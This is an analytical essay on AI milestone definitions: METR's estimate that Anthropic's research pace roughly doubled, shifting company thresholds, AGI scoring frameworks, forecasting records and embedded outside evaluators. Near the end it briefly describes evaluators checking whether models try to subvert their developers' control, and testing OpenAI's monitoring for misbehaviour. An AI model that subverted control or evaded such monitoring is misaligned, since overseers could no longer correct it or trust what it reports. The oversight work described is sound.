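In the second half of 2026, METR had the chance to test the new definition with Anthropic's internal data. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Their data covered training methods, computing power, headcount, employees' use of AI, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts of a future model's performance. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or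 to the unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

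| Calculation | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the last result. The earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

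Unreleased models matter a lot to the result. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could be read as a single jump with no other change in pace, but that this explanation fails once internal models are included. Including the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

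Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this was confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, because methods for speeding up AI research would be valuable to competitors and dangerous if used carelessly. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. But it warned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider with full access might have reached a different conclusion.

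### The dispute over "less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic had addressed the same question in its August risk report, which assessed its models as of 15 July. The company said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version and found it less confident. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

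METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Both descriptions are correct, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below two, and the public wording left out that uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

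*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July, although it was "plausible" that it had. So METR's complaint was mainly about how Anthropic had described a borderline case.

By November, some people no longer thought the judgment was a close one. Cotra concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because progress was about twice as fast and AI was probably the main reason. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

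One reasonable objection to that conclusion is that the policy compares the current pace not only with the fastest sustained pace Anthropic had seen before significant help from AI, but also with the pace it would expect now without such help. Suppose the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI caused 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so the current pace is only about 1.67 times as fast. On a strict reading, Anthropic would have needed to double the 1.2, reaching a pace of 2.4, to qualify. But the 80 percent is a guess, and METR's range for the overall speed-up extends well above 2.4, so the published figures are not enough to determine whether Anthropic met the threshold.

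### Anthropic's announcement in a share prospectus

Anthropic settled the matter another way, in the prospectus for its share sale. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph.

On 26 October Anthropic wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had previously failed to notice one in time, and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on anything it had seen its current models do.

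The policy allows this, because the July wording covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. A good argument for including expectations is that benchmarks measure finished models, so they reflect research from months earlier. A company that waited for benchmarks to confirm a doubling would start its precautions late. Anthropic's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration supports this argument.

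An expectation is also much harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It had stopped METR from publishing evidence that included forecasts for future models. The company disclosed one of the most important findings in the policy's history in a risk warning to investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

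Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, reports that this model did not appear to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's direction, but they leave Anthropic's duties unclear. The company must get a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has, this rule may not apply yet. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

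### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, included research automation in a broader category called model autonomy, along with abilities such as a model copying itself to other computers. The April 2025 version made AI self-improvement its own category, with two levels.

A model is at the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Models at this level require stronger security. A model is at the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out what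 safeguards would be adequate.

The High level is more demanding than the automated research intern that OpenAI claimed in September 2026, since High is based on a mid-career engineer, who is senior to an intern. OpenAI could therefore announce the intern without implying that its models had reached High. The difference is smaller than the job titles suggest, because High depends on the total effect on researchers and does not require the assistant to work alone. Several agents that each need some help might together be as useful as one good engineer. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, which has its own tests, so the rating implies nothing about self-improvement.

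Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, while the speed test for OpenAI's 2025 Critical level is a fivefold increase. If METR's estimate for Anthropic had been about OpenAI, it would have been less than halfway to that level, which requires a halt.

Google DeepMind changed one of its thresholds from what a model could do to what people have already done with it. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, described models that could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory. By September 2025, the corresponding level described a model that people had already used to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. A separate level covers models able to replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at a similar cost. Past acceleration is easier to establish than potential acceleration, but the newer wording gives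 no advance warning. Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording avoids that problem but relies on forecasts.

### Looser thresholds, or more checkable ones?

Critics can argue that companies loosened their thresholds as their models came close to reaching them. The companies can reply that they replaced wording that was too vague to measure with criteria people can check. Which account fits Anthropic's changes depends on the revision.

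The February 2026 rewrite fits the critics' account best. The new replacement test requires an AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff, not just its most junior member, so it is much harder to meet. Anthropic could have kept the entry-level test and made its existing, separate threshold for dramatic acceleration more precise. Instead, it removed the entry-level test two weeks after describing how hard it had become to rule out that a model met it.

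The new policy also shifts the burden of proof. Under the old policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This was sensible for a threshold that was hard to measure, because doubt led to more caution. The new threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so doubt no longer has to lead to more caution.

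Anthropic has a fairly good defence on the entry-level threshold. ASL-3 security was already in place. The rewritten policy also has a threshold for AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage, at which Anthropic reports on their behaviour and how it monitors them. These reports cover most of what the written case under R&D-4 was for, without anyone having to decide whether Claude is as good as a junior researcher. The more serious loss was at the higher threshold, where protection against governments went from a requirement to a recommendation.

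The companies' account fits the April revision better. Anthropic could interpret "dramatic acceleration" however it wanted, while a doubling of overall progress was specific enough that METR tried to measure it. But Anthropic chose the one of two available readings that it was less likely to have met already. The definition is also harder to check than it looks, since METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable methods, falling on both sides of the twofold threshold.

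The July revision is harder to classify. Anthropic's reasoning is sound if the aim is to detect runaway self-improvement, but the change also excluded cases where AI does much of the research, which is a good reason for extra security whatever the overall pace. The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date used for the August report's assessment of Anthropic's models. There is no public evidence that Anthropic changed the wording to get a particular result in that report, and the estimate of 1.97 makes that motive seem unlikely.

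Anthropic's decision in November to declare its threshold met counts against the idea that it was simply trying to avoid the threshold, because the evidence was uncertain enough that it could have waited for months. It may have had other reasons to declare it, since a company selling shares can get into legal trouble for omitting a known risk, and some investors would be glad to hear that its research was speeding up. The declaration would also have restricted Anthropic much more a year earlier, when version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security before the company could train or deploy a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress.

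## Definitions and measurements that do not depend on the companies

Anthropic wrote and revised its own threshold for automated research, then announced that it had met the threshold. OpenAI had just as much control over its "research intern" milestone. People outside the companies have tried to write definitions before anyone could claim to meet them, and to have someone with less at stake judge whether a system meets them. These definitions are mostly more exact than the companies' but have their own problems. Some outsiders can now examine the companies' best systems, but they have been studying other questions.

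### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) is the most detailed attempt at an independent definition. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Tegmark, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI.

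To make their definition testable, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. For over a century, psychologists have given people mental tests and studied which scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory sorts the results into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, each made up of narrower ones. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one standard list and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They turned the rest into ten domains worth ten points each, and a system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI under their definition.

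| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
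| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing speech and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

This definition settles several questions that the Charter leaves open. It compares AI with a well-educated adult and doesn't count physical work or earnings. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the reported $100 billion test, arguing that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

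Hendrycks and colleagues also care how a system gets its results. Their memory questions are ordinary, such as what is on the user's grocery list or what the main conflict was in a film the user showed the system last weekend. GPT-5 got no points for them. Developers often work around this weakness by giving a model a huge amount of text to reread each time. The researchers call this a "capability contortion" and think it is expensive and will fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Brockman's test, by contrast, was whether a model could work alone for long periods and operate a computer. An agent that kept good notes could pass it without remembering anything.

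The definition lists tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time, so a company cannot pass by memorising the answers. The disadvantage is that two graders can reach different totals.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. No newer score seems to have been widely adopted, so it is unclear how close GPT-6 Astra came. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still used the scores from the 2025 paper.

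### Does the weighting matter?

Most of the criticism concerns adding up the ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects to treating intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scored 90 percent on speed and zero on long-term memory storage would still earn nine points for speed, and Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to the plain average and proposes a measure of coherence across the abilities.

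The choice of average can change the result greatly. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 would score 0 by this method instead of 57. If its memory storage score rose from 0 to 10 percent, the geometric mean would jump to about 49, while the plain average would rise by one point.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They say that other weights could be reasonable, that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and that people should report all ten scores along with the total.

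The weighting does not affect whether a system is AGI, because a total of 100 requires full marks in every domain. A company could choose convenient weights to exaggerate how close it was, but not to reach AGI early. A more serious worry is that full marks may be too high a standard. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, and many well-educated adults have not.

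### The case for dropping the goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues think it is a mistake to seek a better definition of AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they argue that the term makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. One of the six traps they list is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and wrongly assume they want the same thing. Another is treating the choice of goal as neutral when it depends on values. They recommend that researchers name specific goals, accept that several different ones are worthwhile and include more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

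A written definition helps dispel the illusion of consensus because it lets readers see that they disagree, but the choice of definition still isn't neutral. Hendrycks and colleagues give one point each to planning and to moving a mouse pointer quickly, though few employers would value the two equally. Their example questions are in English and, as they acknowledge, tied to a particular culture.

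When Altman and Pachocki set a date for an automated researcher instead of trying to define AGI, they chose a more specific goal, but it was still vague. The paper by Hendrycks and colleagues defines a stricter version, "recursive AI", as an AI that can carry out the entire process of AI research and development, and create markedly better systems, without human input. OpenAI's goal for 2028 allows human supervision, so a much weaker system could meet it.

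A measure of generality is still useful because a government that tracked only specific abilities, such as finding software flaws or designing proteins, might not notice that one system had acquired nearly all of them.

### Definitions for people who keep score

Forecasters need exact definitions because somebody eventually has to decide who was right. One much-used question comes from the forecasting website Metaculus, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies that question's criteria for a play-money market.

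The question is about a single unified software system, which excludes a collection of specialized systems. The Charter's plural "systems" leaves it unclear whether such a collection would count. Each task must be one that at least some humans can complete. One task is to reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose the machine and participants can send text, images and audio during the conversation.

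The system must also be publicly announced, so the internal system that Altman expected by the end of 2026 would not count unless OpenAI announced it, however capable it was.

These criteria are far easier to apply than a claim about "most economically valuable work", but they measure something slightly different. A machine could fail the Turing test without being any less intelligent, because it knew too much, answered too quickly, or had been trained by its developer never to pretend to be human. A machine could also pass and still fall short of what people mean by AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the worry that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might satisfy the criteria. Traders in that small market put the chance that the criteria were too weak at 76 percent. The market's creator will settle it by deciding whether the winning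 system feels general enough to call AGI, which is uncomfortably close to Altman's test for his own forecast.

AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress that a small group of forecasters published in 2025, relies on a narrower milestone called the superhuman coder. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* defines it as a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AGI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

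An AI could write 90 percent of the lines of code by doing the easy ones, but a superhuman coder has to do the hard ones too. The definition of a superhuman coder also says which human to compare it with and includes cost. Amodei's forecast about 90 percent of code specified none of this. Even with the stricter definition, the forecasters treat a superhuman coder as a step that would speed up AI research, whereas OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that beat an advanced programmer.

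However, the forecast is for when the leading company will develop such a system internally, so the company's own employees would be the first people able to check whether the system meets the definition.

The AI 2027 forecasters changed their minds too. In May 2025, Eli Lifland responded to feedback by moving his expected date moderately later, according to the notes in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*. The group published a new model on 31 December 2025. Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something, but this group also began switching to a different milestone, the "automated coder", which they described as somewhat weaker.

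That change narrowed the definition, and critics of the companies should count it as a narrowing. It did less harm than most such changes because the forecasters said the new milestone was weaker and left the old definition online, so anyone can still score the original forecast.

### Progress was faster than most people expected

The forecasting record is strong evidence against the explanation that companies reworded their targets to lower them and hide disappointing progress in AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

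| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
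| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Even AI 2027, which many readers had found absurdly aggressive, was fairly close. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in the scenario. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

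Todd's scoring has some weaknesses. Todd picked the forecasts and was grading some of Todd's own, several of which were informal. Other forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's forecasts for the end of that year with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, against an actual 40.7, but the forecasts were too low by 12.6 points on a test of simple computer use and by 20 points on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. These forecasts also underestimated progress, though, and the later misses in Todd's list are too big to be explained by how Todd picked the forecasts.

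So the companies generally weren't hiding slow progress. They may still have been hiding missed dates, because a company can advance quickly and still break a promise that assumed even faster progress. Company leaders were the main group that Todd found too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits this rule well if it applies only to Anthropic, where it came true several months late.

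Rapid progress was itself a reason to change the wording of the safety policies. Anthropic removed its entry-level researcher threshold just as its models became hard to tell apart from one that met it. If progress had been slow, Anthropic could have kept the old threshold at no disadvantage to itself.

Faster progress on tests did not bring large effects on output or employment, and Todd and most other forecasters had expected none by this point. Someone who thinks AGI should be visible in economic statistics can accept every number in the table and still deny that AGI has arrived.

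### How quickly a fixed test wears out

It is difficult to stop a company from changing its definition of a milestone, even with a benchmark that has fixed questions written by someone else and a numerical result. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the puzzles mentioned earlier, is an example.

When the ARC Prize foundation launched a benchmark in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1 percent on it. By September, GPT-6 Astra had an almost perfect score with extra tools, but only 66 percent with the standard setup. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent in November with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3 percent without it.

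Suppose that in March a company had promised AGI and defined it as 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The definition would have been exact, public and fixed in advance, and an independent foundation would have judged the result. Within six months, the company could have claimed success if its definition allowed extra tools, but it would have missed the target with the standard setup. Few people would have thought to argue about that detail in March. ARC Prize's comments on Astra suggest that it would not have called even the successful result AGI.

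Steady progress can produce a rise this fast. Todd points out that an improvement from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20. A score that doubles every month goes from 1 percent to 64 percent in half a year, and for most of that time the test looks too hard for AI. People who choose a benchmark for a milestone several years away are therefore likely to choose one that AI will pass well before it reaches the milestone.

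Companies can also train for a test once they know what it looks like. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on material very similar to the questions, and suggest that evaluators rephrase questions or write new ones. Better preparation and better reasoning both raise the score, and readers can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed. At least nobody could have raised the standard-setup results by building special tools around the model.

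A broad list of tasks, like the one in *A Definition of AGI*, goes out of date more slowly because graders can keep replacing the questions, but people have to trust the graders.

### Judging which research is worth doing

A milestone can also easily leave out the ability to decide what to work on. OpenAI's definition of a research intern covers "well-defined" tasks, which means somebody else has already chosen the question. Researchers call the ability to choose well "research taste", and two projects in 2026 tried to measure it.

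In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose one proposal from each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had just reached 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, scored below chance.

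With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so the results are too imprecise to rank the models or to show that newer ones had got worse. They suggest that the models were well short of human judgement and that improvement on other tasks had not carried over to this one.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research ideas proposed by AI with the ideas that human researchers went on to publish. Expert reviewers thought the AI proposals that matched no published human idea were the least likely to succeed. The paper therefore concludes that the models have a deficit in taste, rather than just a preference for different research.

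The averages don't show how much the scores overlap. In one case, a reviewer gave a real 2026 paper 25 for overall quality, gave a proposal from a small open model 50, and guessed that AI had written both. Reviewers who can be that hard on human work may be an imperfect standard. Both projects also measure agreement with experts, or experts' expectations, so an AI with better judgement than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them. The only way to avoid this is to carry out the proposed research and see what works, which is slow and expensive.

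Still, a company could include a test like this in its definition of an automated researcher, which would make the milestone considerably harder to meet. OpenAI, for example, could require taste of the "true automated AI researcher" it aims to build by March 2028.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Outsiders cannot apply even a good definition if only the company can see the evidence. Outside access began to widen in the autumn of 2026. Companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators under what they called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff would have access like that of employees.

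Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

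These terms restrict Anthropic more than the earlier ones did. When METR estimated how much AI research had sped up, the company could redact anything that wasn't public. METR's next reports will show how much difference the narrower categories make.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. How fast a company's research is going, and why, is harder to discuss openly because that information is more valuable to competitors. Outsiders would need the same information to confirm that AI had automated research.

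Outside reviewers can also catch ordinary mistakes. METR checked the staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Two of them published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) collects the terms for the other two in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

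| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring is planned | Versions of the model from that run, and records of its behaviour | Its own findings, subject to confidentiality |
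| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | One report, with nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working within OpenAI | Mostly for OpenAI's own staff, with some findings made public |

Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce clearly falls short of that, but welcomes it as a voluntary step. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. However, Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

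Apollo ran into trouble within weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the project and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding as a result. The public knows this only because Apollo insisted on being allowed to explain the limits of its work.

None of these groups is responsible for deciding whether a company has reached a milestone. METR came closest when it measured the quantity that Anthropic's research threshold depends on, but Anthropic decided whether it had met the threshold. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft provided for an expert panel to rule on AGI, but the panel appears to have been dropped along with the AGI clause.

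Apollo's project shows how such a ruling could work. It starts from four claims written in advance, one of which is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo then examines the evidence and reports what it concluded and what it could not assess. OpenAI could give an assessor a similar claim about its research agents, for example that they finish most three-day tasks without a person intervening. The assessor could draw a random sample of tasks from the company's records, including those that OpenAI's classifier excluded, and have experienced researchers judge the results. The assessment would take weeks but would not require any new science.

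It would work less well for Altman's forecast that OpenAI would have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, because he was talking about an internal system. Transluce is due to be working with at least one internal-only model when the deadline passes, but it has agreed not to publish results about that model.
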